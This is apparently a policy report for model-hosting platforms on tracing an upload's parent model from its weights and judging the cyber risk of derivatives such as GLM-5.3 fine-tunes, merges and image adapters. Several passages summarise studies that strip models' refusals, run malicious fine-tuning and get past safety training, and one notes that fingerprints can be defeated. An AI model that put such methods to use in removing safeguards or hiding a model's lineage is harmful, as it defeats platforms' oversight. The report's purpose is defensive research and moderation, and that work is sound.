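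The tool reports a parent only if p is at least 0.90. It then classifies the upload as an exact copy, a compressed copy, a fine-tune, a more heavily retrained descendant or a likely merge. If p is between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the models may belong to the same family but that this is unresolved. It gives the same result when two related bases score within 0.03 of each other, as Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3 can. The other two verdicts are "no match" and, when the tool cannot gather enough evidence, "insufficient".

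Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious settings because they consider a false accusation worse than failing to identify a parent model. They had in mind a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the spread curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued for days about whether 0.927 was high, until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. modelDNA therefore prints the range for unrelated models beside every score, and its strongest wording is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model. A host that has to explain a decision to an uploader could use the same wording.

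Even a small host could run such a tool routinely. Checking 3,000 new uploads a day at two minutes each would take 100 hours of machine time, which five ordinary computers could provide. For the backlog, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that only 97,940 of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face had more than 100 downloads. Another five computers could fingerprint those 97,940 in about four weeks, though many are not language models and would need a different tool.

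### What the benchmark proves

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 real models whose developers had documented the parent outside the `base_model` field. They scored two of these separately because they expected the tool to decline to answer, which left 13 true parent–child pairs. For comparison, they used 107 pairs of models from different families, many of them similar in design. The tool gave every true pair a probability above 0.94 and always ranked the right parent first among eight candidates. No wrong pair scored above 0.66, so there were no false positives.

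This is a good result from a small sample. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still make no errors on 107 of them about one time in 20 (0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05). Likewise, a tool that recognised only 79% of true parents would find all 13 about one time in 20. The true uncertainty is larger because the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

An error rate of 2.8% would be serious because the tool compares each upload with 37 bases. If the errors were independent, an upload unrelated to all of them would have a 65% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.972³⁷ ≈ 0.65). The real rate is very probably much lower, because the highest wrong score was well short of the threshold, but 107 pairs are too few to establish that. A host can reduce the risk by checking only the parent that the complainant or the card names, which takes one comparison instead of 37.

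The benchmark also didn't test whether modelDNA could rule out wrong parents from the right family. For example, Zephyr is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B version 0.1, but the benchmark didn't test whether the tool could rule out version 0.3 as its parent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that modelDNA finds the right family than that it finds the right version. A host needs to know the version to compare test scores.

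A "no match" result from modelDNA doesn't show that a model is original, because the tool can fail to match a derivative to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir scored two such derivatives separately. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B had extended it from 32 layers to 48, and modelDNA reported no match because it can't yet line up models of different depths. The other model was compressed in a format the tool doesn't unpack. modelDNA gave no verdict on that one, although it still ranked the right parent first.

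The tool can also find the right parent but mislabel the relationship. It classed one fine-tune of Llama 2 as a compressed copy because the training had changed the weights so little that the direct match was 0.9998. It can also mistake a heavily compressed copy for a fine-tune, because the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from a light fine-tune. A moderator who sees the label "compressed copy" should not rule out further training.

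### Taking a merge apart

A merge has several parents, and a complaint may concern only one of them. With B for the base and W₁ and W₂ for two fine-tunes, the usual merging formula comes to

W = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂

and the three coefficients add up to one whatever the λs are. Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, the numbers it takes from the merge are the same mixture of the numbers it takes from the parents. If y is the sample from the merge, x₀ the sample from the shared base, and x₁ and x₂ the samples from the two fine-tunes, then

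y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, with α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 1

and the tool looks for the αs that fit best.

It needs the condition that they add up to one because the parents are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. Without the condition, the fit could replace a large share of one parent with another and hardly change the total, so tiny errors would produce wildly wrong coefficients. With it, the tool can subtract the base from everything:

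y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

The right-hand side now contains only the weight changes from each fine-tune. Separate training runs tend to change the weights in almost unrelated directions, so their contributions are easy to tell apart.

For example, suppose two weights are 0.50 and 0.20 in the base, 0.54 and 0.21 in one fine-tune, 0.48 and 0.25 in the other, and 0.51 and 0.23 in the merge. Subtracting the base gives the equations 0.01 = 0.04α₁ − 0.02α₂ and 0.03 = 0.01α₁ + 0.05α₂. The only solution is α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, so the merge took half of each fine-tune's changes. Since the coefficients add up to one, α₀ is 0. Real merges involve rounding and other noise, so the tool fits about half a million weight positions at once.

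Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges whose makers had published the recipe. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral in proportions that vary from layer to layer, with one pattern for the attention grids and the opposite pattern for the others. The method recovered both patterns, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.970 between the recovered and published proportions. Its only noticeable errors were in the first layer, where the two parents are so similar that no method could separate them.

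The result for Monarch-7B was less clear. Its maker had merged three fine-tunes with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with about −0.01 for the base, but classified the result as "ambiguous" rather than as a merge.

Monarch-7B was labelled "ambiguous" because of a separate check on whether a model is a merge at all. The tool measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it allows a mixture. An exact merge removes nearly all of that error, and a merge that someone then trained further removes about 40%. But an ordinary fine-tune with only one parent also improves by about 25%, because adding another parent always improves the fit a little. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require at least 30% before the tool calls a model a merge. Monarch-7B reached 21.9%, partly because two of its three parents had changed in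 almost the same way (a correlation of 0.987) and partly because its maker had used a merging method that randomly discards some of each parent's changes. A lower threshold would have correctly identified Monarch-7B as a merge but would have misclassified some ordinary fine-tunes. When the tool returns "ambiguous" with a plausible recipe, a host has good reason to ask the uploader about those parents, but the result doesn't establish that the model was made from them.

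Someone also has to suspect a merge and name the candidates. The ordinary scan reports a likely merge only if the parents come from different families, but people most often merge models that share a base. The weights also depend heavily on which candidates are listed. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone, and when the list included Monarch-7B, the tool correctly gave it a weight of 1.000. When the list contained Monarch-7B's own parents but not Monarch-7B, the tool spread the weight among them and gave one of them 0.44. It did not call the result a merge, but a moderator who looked only at the weights would have wrongly concluded that AlphaMonarch-7B was merged from those models. These test models all belong to the Mistral family, so it is unclear how well the method works on other families.

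### Other ways to trace a model

Other methods from 2026 answer questions that modelDNA leaves open, though most need more information or more computing power.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test for whether two models are related, even after a great deal of further training. The test multiplies the grids inside each layer together and removes the part of the product that all trained models have in common, leaving a signature specific to the model and its descendants. Compared with Llama-2-7B, the official chat version scored 0.995 and a fine-tune called Vicuna scored 0.996, while CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same design all scored below 0.001. With only seven independent models for comparison, the p-value under Thakur and Khoury's procedure can't be lower than 1/8, or 0.125, however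 large the gap in scores. The method needs both models to have the same depth and width, and it can't show which came first.

The host can usually tell from upload dates which of two related models came first, but the dates mislead if someone re-uploads an old model under a new name. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) works out the order from the weights, using a third model from the same family, called a witness. In an invented example with two weights, suppose the parent is at (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two fine-tunes are unrelated, with a cosine of 0. The directions from one fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune are similar, with a cosine of about 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

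In real families the average was 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. With one witness, the method got 95.3% of decisions right across 176 language models in 16 families, and using every available witness raised this to 99.4%. The evaluation took about eight hours on a single graphics processor. The method was less good at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Li and colleagues assume the host already knows the family, and don't try to identify the parents of a merge. They also took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the records.

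*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a parent model from a grandparent by comparing how the models respond to a set of test inputs. In families of small image classifiers, true parents typically scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57, and unrelated models mostly below 0.2. This method would help when a model card names only the root model. However, the host would have to run the models, train an additional network on known families, and get material from the parent's owner, such as the weights from which the parent's training began. Shang and colleagues used two data-centre graphics processors. A host could justify this work for an important dispute, but not for every complaint.

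Ogawa and colleagues reconstruct family trees of models without reading the weights. Training a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to examples of that task, and its descendants mostly keep the increase. A model should therefore differ from its parent on one task and from its grandparent on two. In 25 small trees they built, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time with the training examples and 56% with only similar ones, compared with about 17% for guessing. The method assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows every task, and it excludes merges.

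A host has little reason to accept those conditions, because it has the weights. On the same trees, a simple comparison of distances between the weights found every parent–child link, but not which model was the parent. Methods that look only at outputs are more useful to someone investigating a commercial service whose weights are secret. The method in *Beyond QA Matching*, which also works from outputs, found the right parent for all 22 models in its benchmark, but the host would have to run each model to use it.

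High similarity doesn't always mean descent, either. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) studied over 110 pairs of models and distinguished pairs with a common base from pairs that only belong to the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba trained separately by a similar process. An older method based on spread curves gave overlapping scores to pairs from the same series and unrelated pairs. The paper's own method, which compares the overall size of the numbers in each layer, separated the groups better. Overall size and standard deviation are nearly the same for numbers that average about zero, so the improvement may come mostly from which grids each method compares. Either way, a moderator should not rely on a spread curve alone, and modelDNA's direct match is a useful check when the two models have the same shape.

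### Where lineage evidence runs out

Weights can show which model an upload started from, but an uploader can also transfer an ability by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If an uploader fine-tuned a harmless base on thousands of answers from a model that is good at writing exploits, modelDNA would correctly report the base as the parent but would not identify the model that supplied the skill. If the uploader instead trained a new model from scratch on those answers, there would be no parent to find. Thakur and Khoury tested such imitators, which scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models.

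*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) concludes that detecting distillation from the finished model alone is quite difficult. It is easier with an earlier version of the same model and a list of possible teacher models, because the investigator can then measure which teacher's outputs the later version favors more than the earlier one did. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also compares the model's answers with those of candidate teachers. A host will seldom have a good list of candidates, so a complainant who suspects a particular teacher should name it in the complaint.

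An adapter contains only changes to a base model's weights, so the host can't identify the base by comparing weights. The dimensions of the adapter's matrices rule out bases of the wrong size, but several models may still fit. The host then has to rely on the name in the configuration file or on what the uploader says.

Gaps in the reference collection are easier to fix. modelDNA started with 37 bases, and it can't identify a parent it hasn't fingerprinted. Bin Adil and Aamir had planned to include 41, but the tool can't read some older file formats, so four are missing. A host could build a much larger collection from its own files, including popular fine-tunes that other people build on. It could then catch intermediate steps that model cards leave out, though more comparisons would mean more chances of a false match.

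A determined uploader can defeat fingerprints, including some that researchers had believed robust. A match with a known model is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one, and a host that finds no match should record the parent model as unknown.

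## What the parent's test record says about the upload

Once a host knows an upload's parent, it can look for tests that others have already run on that parent. A moderator can read the results in an hour or two, without any computing power. Repeating the tests can be expensive. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights, so even at one byte per weight it fills about 750 gigabytes, and a host would have to rent data-centre machines just to load it.

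Most parent models have no test record. Government institutes and AI companies mainly test the open models that look strongest at release. But someone who wants a dangerous derivative has good reason to start from one of those models, so a test record probably exists for a larger share of serious complaints than of uploads in general.

### What two governments measured on GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing the model on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). A host that received a complaint about a GLM-5.2 derivative in the first month after release would have had no CAISI results to consult.

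The hacking findings in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rest mainly on two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Automatic checks test for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its Mythos Preview. In CTF-Archive, which draws on 285 difficult puzzles from a cybersecurity training platform, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Opus 4.8 48.4% and Mythos Preview 65.6%.

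CAISI also placed models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The method estimates model abilities and task difficulties together, so it can compare models that were given partly different tests. On CAISI's version of the scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

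The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with different tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. Eighteen of these suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, though it trusts the network result less because it has fewer such tests. The simulated network also had no defenders.

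A moderator can use these results to check a claim such as "this model can attack a company network by itself". But neither institute named a score above which a model is too dangerous to host, and neither measured how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but scored only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. So if a complainant says that a GLM-5.2 derivative can help someone make a biological weapon, CAISI's results show that the parent was fairly willing to discuss the subject, but not how much it knew.

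### Derivatives that keep the parent's abilities

Applying a parent's scores to an upload is safest when the upload is a compressed copy. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 come from a compressed version that stores each weight in one byte, half the original size. CAISI chose that version because Z.ai appeared to serve it to its own customers. To check that compression had lost nothing important, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

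Heavier compression, the kind that fits a model onto a home computer, loses more capability. Good science scores also don't guarantee that a copy can carry out an attack lasting hundreds of steps, where small errors can add up. But compression adds no new capability, so the parent's score is a reasonable ceiling for the copy, provided that the uploader did nothing else to it. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed copies and three fine-tunes, so if uploaders labelled them correctly, compressed copies are by far the most common case as well as the easiest for a host to assess.

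The evidence is nearly as good for models that have lost only their refusals. Anthropic's researchers made such a version of GLM-5.3 for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused between 2% and 12% and answered science questions no less well. The evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic had compared how well the two versions wrote exploits, but there is no obvious reason why that skill would be easier to damage than the ability to answer science questions.

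Removing refusals can make a model look more capable if the original refused part of the test. In an invented example, a parent refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 60% of the others right, for 42 correct answers. A derivative with the same knowledge and no refusals would get 60. A complainant could present the 18-point gap as proof that the uploader had taught the model something. Before accepting that claim, the host should check how many of the parent's failures were refusals.

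CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit but state no malicious purpose. Refusals therefore probably didn't lower its ExploitBench score, and a derivative that no longer refuses requests should score about the same. If a derivative scores much higher under the same conditions, the host should suspect further training.

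### When training adds ability

GLM-5.3 shows how wrong the inference from parent to derivative can go. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the training that follows pretraining. The card gives these scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
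| ExploitBench | Build attacks on V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build attacks, 869 tasks | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Long tasks on a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws and much better at turning them into working attacks. A host that judged GLM-5.3 by GLM-5.2's record would have underestimated its ability to build exploits by more than half.

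Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Both accounts can be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them. In that case, a host might see a harmless-looking description of the training data, such as "bug finding", on a model that had also become better at exploiting bugs.

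The card's notes describe how Z.ai ran the cyber tests on GLM-5.3 but don't specify whether GLM-5.2 had the same set-up, which weakens the comparison. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since tested both models under the same conditions, and its results show that test settings can make a model look much less capable than it is. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

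With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight of the 41 vulnerabilities, and GLM-5.2 on none. If the models were equally good and the eight successes fell at random among the 82 attempts, GLM-5.3 would get all eight only about 0.3% of the time, so the improvement is real. But anyone who had seen only the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's extra training had made the model worse. When software checks that an attack works, a mistake in the set-up is much more likely to hide an ability than to create the appearance of one, so a host should give a parent's low score less weight than a high one.

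Four organisations have now published ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3, and at first glance they seem to disagree badly:

| Tester | How it counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit, three runs combined | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 | 21.4% | 61.1% |
| Japan's institute, first run | Partial credit, one attempt | 17.5% | 3.8% |
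| Japan's institute, new settings | Partial credit, one attempt | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only | not given | 12% |

Anthropic's figure is the lowest of the valid ones because Anthropic gives no credit for an attack that gets only most of the way. A complainant could honestly report 61% for a derivative, compare it with Anthropic's 12% for the parent, and appear to have found a large gain. A host should therefore compare an upload's score only with a parent's score that was measured the same way.

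Vonk reports that in another Anthropic test, based on 100 tasks in open-source software, GLM-5.3 took complete control of the program's execution 4% of the time and GLM-5.2 never did. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly, took complete control 6% of the time. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview produced 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 50 for GLM-5.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

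Vonk contrasts Anthropic's alarm with CAISI's assessment that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best American models. The two are more consistent than they seem. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, so a model roughly equal to Mythos Preview would be about four months behind.

The Japanese institute notes that ExploitBench runs V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and that its vulnerabilities are public, so a model may have read about them in training. Anthropic's researchers avoided both limits by testing GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In separate simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best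 result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

### Whether an uploader could do the same

Z.ai is a listed company with its own researchers and a great deal of computing power. Most of the people a host deals with have neither, and the host needs to know how much capability they could add to a model.

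OpenAI studied something close to this before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in a coding environment.

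Even after this, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of the open models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and the cyber version was no better than the best of them. OpenAI treated these results as one reason to release the model.

This was a stronger test than most hosts will see, since OpenAI's researchers had better training tools than almost any uploader. But its conclusion depended on gpt-oss and on the other models available in August 2025, so a host can't infer from it that a fine-tune from an ordinary account adds little. Open models have since moved far ahead of that comparison group. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out six months after OpenAI's study.

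GLM-5.3 undermines the conclusion more directly. Z.ai had the model practice on cyber tasks with automatic feedback, the same general approach OpenAI used, and more than doubled its score on building exploits. One possible explanation is that practice helps more when the starting model is already good at long programming tasks, because it then succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. Z.ai may also have trained for much longer. Published results don't separate the two explanations. The difference matters to a host because an uploader can download a strong starting model for free but may lack Z.ai's training budget.

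The parent's record gives a starting estimate of a fine-tune's capabilities but doesn't set a firm upper limit on them. The estimate is fairly good if the uploader used a small set of chat examples, and poor if the uploader describes large-scale practice on hacking tasks. OpenAI's results have aged more than its method of comparison, and a host can still check whether a fine-tune does anything that the best open models available that month don't.

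### What merges inherit

The parents of a merge may have very different test records, and a platform can't tell from the arithmetic of merging which abilities will survive. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one fine-tune raised a weight by 0.04, the other lowered it by 0.02, and the merge raised it by 0.01, keeping a quarter of the first change and reversing the second. If this happened at most of the weights that mattered, the merge could lose both parents' skills. In practice, two fine-tunes often change weights in nearly unrelated directions, and then both skills have a good chance of surviving.

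*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) describes merging WizardLM, which was trained to follow instructions, with WizardMath, which was trained on mathematics. On a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, WizardLM had scored 2.2% and WizardMath 64.2%. The merged model scored 66.3% and could still follow instructions. Its lead over WizardMath is only a little more than one standard error and may be luck. But it clearly inherited the mathematical skill in full, whereas a host that averaged the parents' scores would have predicted about 33%.

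Weak safety training can carry over too. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise, so one unsafe parent can make a merge of otherwise safe models unsafe. If lineage evidence shows that one parent had its refusals removed, the host should expect the merge to refuse less often than its other parents do, and can check this with a short test.

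Good published comparisons of a merge's hazardous abilities with those of each parent are hard to find. Studies of merging usually measure mathematics, programming and general knowledge, often in models much smaller than GLM-5.3. A school mathematics problem can be solved in a few lines, but an exploit may take hundreds of steps, so a merge that has lost a little reliability at each step could fail at the exploit. For example, a model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and one that is 98% reliable has about a 0.2% chance. Real models can notice and correct some of their errors, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but school mathematics is still a weak guide. Until someone publishes better evidence, the sensible course is to look up every parent's score and treat the highest as a plausible result for the merge. A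 complainant who alleges more than that should supply a test of the merge itself.

### Marginal risk

Suppose the parent's record shows that a derivative is probably good at writing exploits. The derivative may still add very little marginal risk, which is the risk an upload adds to what people can already obtain elsewhere, because the parent is just as good and remains available for download. GLM-5.3, for example, had about 410,000 downloads on Hugging Face in a month.

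The case for leaving such a derivative up is strongest when the parent already complied with harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused no exploit-building tasks in CAISI's test, so removing its refusals would hardly change what a hacker could get from it. GLM-5.3's refusals are weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, using techniques they describe as simple. Their altered version cost about $4,400 in computing, and they estimate that an experienced team could produce it for $1,200. Anyone running a model this size already needs data-centre hardware, so the extra cost would deter few of them.

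Skill is an obstacle as well as money. A person may be able to follow instructions for renting a machine and loading a model but not know how to alter one. That person can use an altered model only if someone else shares it, which was Alan Woodward's objection to sharing such models. Compressed copies also widen access, since they add no ability but let people with cheaper equipment use the model. Sharing probably adds the most users for small models that run on a home computer, but those models also have the least dangerous ability to pass on.

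The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who avoided paying for hardware by placing open models on cloud machines they had broken into. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back cybercrime, and that agents running privately at GLM-5.2's level could help criminals with many tasks at once. If Saxe is right, a test of exploit building understates the danger of these models. But the argument applies to the parents as much as the derivatives, so removing a derivative would do little to reduce that danger.

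Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied that visible damage would come quickly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because investigators often learn of a break-in months later and may never find out which model the attacker used.

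Open models also help defenders. Z.ai argued in a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen that advanced security tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, and Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities. A fair comparison must also measure these benefits relative to the parent. A security team that can use the parent gains from a derivative only help with tasks the parent refuses or does badly. For some teams that is a lot, because code that proves a flaw is real can look exactly like an attack, so the parent may refuse to write it.

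Judging each upload separately can also mislead a host. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an unrestricted version of some model, and 100 of them could make one themselves (both numbers are invented). The first upload makes it available to the other 900. Once 30 equivalent versions are up, removing any one of them protects nobody, because 29 remain. Each uploader can truthfully say that their own copy adds nothing, and a host that accepts this argument 30 times will leave all 30 up. The host should estimate what would change if it removed the whole group, allowing for copies on other platforms. The weakness of Hugging Face's decision in October was that it removed one GLM-5.3 derivative while similar ones stayed up.

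An upload's marginal risk also changes over time. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between the best closed models and the open ones that matched them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A fine-tune that can do something no open model could do in September may be unremarkable by the following spring, when a new base model can do the same without extra training. A host that removes an upload because of its marginal risk should record which models it compared the upload with and when, so it can check later whether the reason still holds.

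## Inspecting the weights without running the model

When a host can learn little about a fine-tune or an adapter from the parent model's test results, it needs evidence from the upload itself. The evidence that takes the least compute to obtain comes from calculations on the uploaded weights. An ordinary processor can usually do these calculations for an adapter in seconds, even if the base model needs a data-centre machine to run. A small host could therefore examine every new adapter instead of only the ones that attract complaints.

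Inspecting the file also avoids producing anything harmful, which matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that attempting to generate such material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of intent or success. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the obstacles to testing a model by running it are more practical. Few people have the expertise to judge the outputs, and the work can be distressing.

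### What an image adapter adds

In July 2026, researchers at AISI published a way to screen adapters for image generators using only their weights (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*). The method starts from how a LoRA adapter stores its changes to the model, as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. Such a change is "low-rank", which means the adapter can push the model's internal signals in only a few independent directions, however large the full matrix is. In this study, the number of directions was between 8 and 32.

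In the simplest case there is only one direction:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here x is the list of numbers entering that part of the model, a is the cue that the adapter responds to, w is what the adapter adds when the cue is present, and γ scales the addition. In an adapter trained on woodpeckers, a would match signals that indicate a woodpecker is wanted, and w would push the picture towards one. Suppose a = (1, 2), w = (3, 4) and γ = 1. An input of (1, 1) has a match score of 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, so the adapter adds 3 × (3, 4) = (9, 12), which points the same way as w. An input of (2, −1) has a match score of 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

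A real adapter mixes several directions. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, separates them and sorts them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The leading direction, u₁, is the direction that the adapter adds most strongly to the model's signals. In the example it is (0.6, 0.8), which is w scaled to length one. Doubling or halving every number in the adapter does not change u₁. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues took u₁ from each of 16 grids through which the prompt influences the picture, and joined them into one list of 12,480 numbers.

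### Training on lawful stand-ins

A classifier needs labelled examples to learn which directions go with which subjects. The researchers would not make abuse adapters, so they trained 957 harmless ones, each on a single subject. Of these, 300 were trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, 300 on different genera of living things, and the rest on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The researchers varied the training settings at random so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the settings instead of the subject. They then fitted a logistic regression to most of the adapters and tested it on the others.

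The researchers report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of a category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average over the seven categories was 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the labels. In a separate test of telling apart face adapters for children, youths and adults, the AUROC was 0.993.

AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks adapters, which is easier than classifying each one correctly. When the classifier assigned each adapter to a single category, its accuracy averaged about 76% across the categories.

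Another weakness of the benchmark is that each category came from its own image collection, so the classifier might have recognised the collection instead of the subject. Africa and colleagues checked this with birds, which appeared in two of the collections. When the training set included birds from both, the classifier distinguished bird adapters from the rest with an AUROC of 0.957. When it included birds from only one and the classifier had to recognise those from the other, the AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training. The age test avoids this problem because all its faces came from one collection. But a host would receive adapters trained on other people's pictures, and the bird result suggests that the score would drop on those too.

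The researchers compared their method with one from Suriyakumar and colleagues that does run the model. That method feeds random noise into the image generator with the adapter attached, records the activity inside the network, and stops before producing an image. The AISI version used 1,024 noise inputs with 30 steps each, or about 30,000 passes through the network per adapter.

| Test (AUROC) | Weights only | Running the model on noise |
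|---|---|---|
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Age of faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Combining the two raised the seven-subject figure to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. The comparison may slightly understate how well the noise method works, because AISI recorded activity at only one point in the network, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found that their method worked better when they combined several points.

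### Unrelated uploads and false flags

Most adapters on a platform have nothing to do with anyone's age. A classifier trained only on children, youths and adults has no correct category for a woodpecker adapter, but it must still divide its probability among those three. If it confidently labeled such adapters "child", the host would be overwhelmed by false flags. It should instead abstain by giving each category a probability of about one third.

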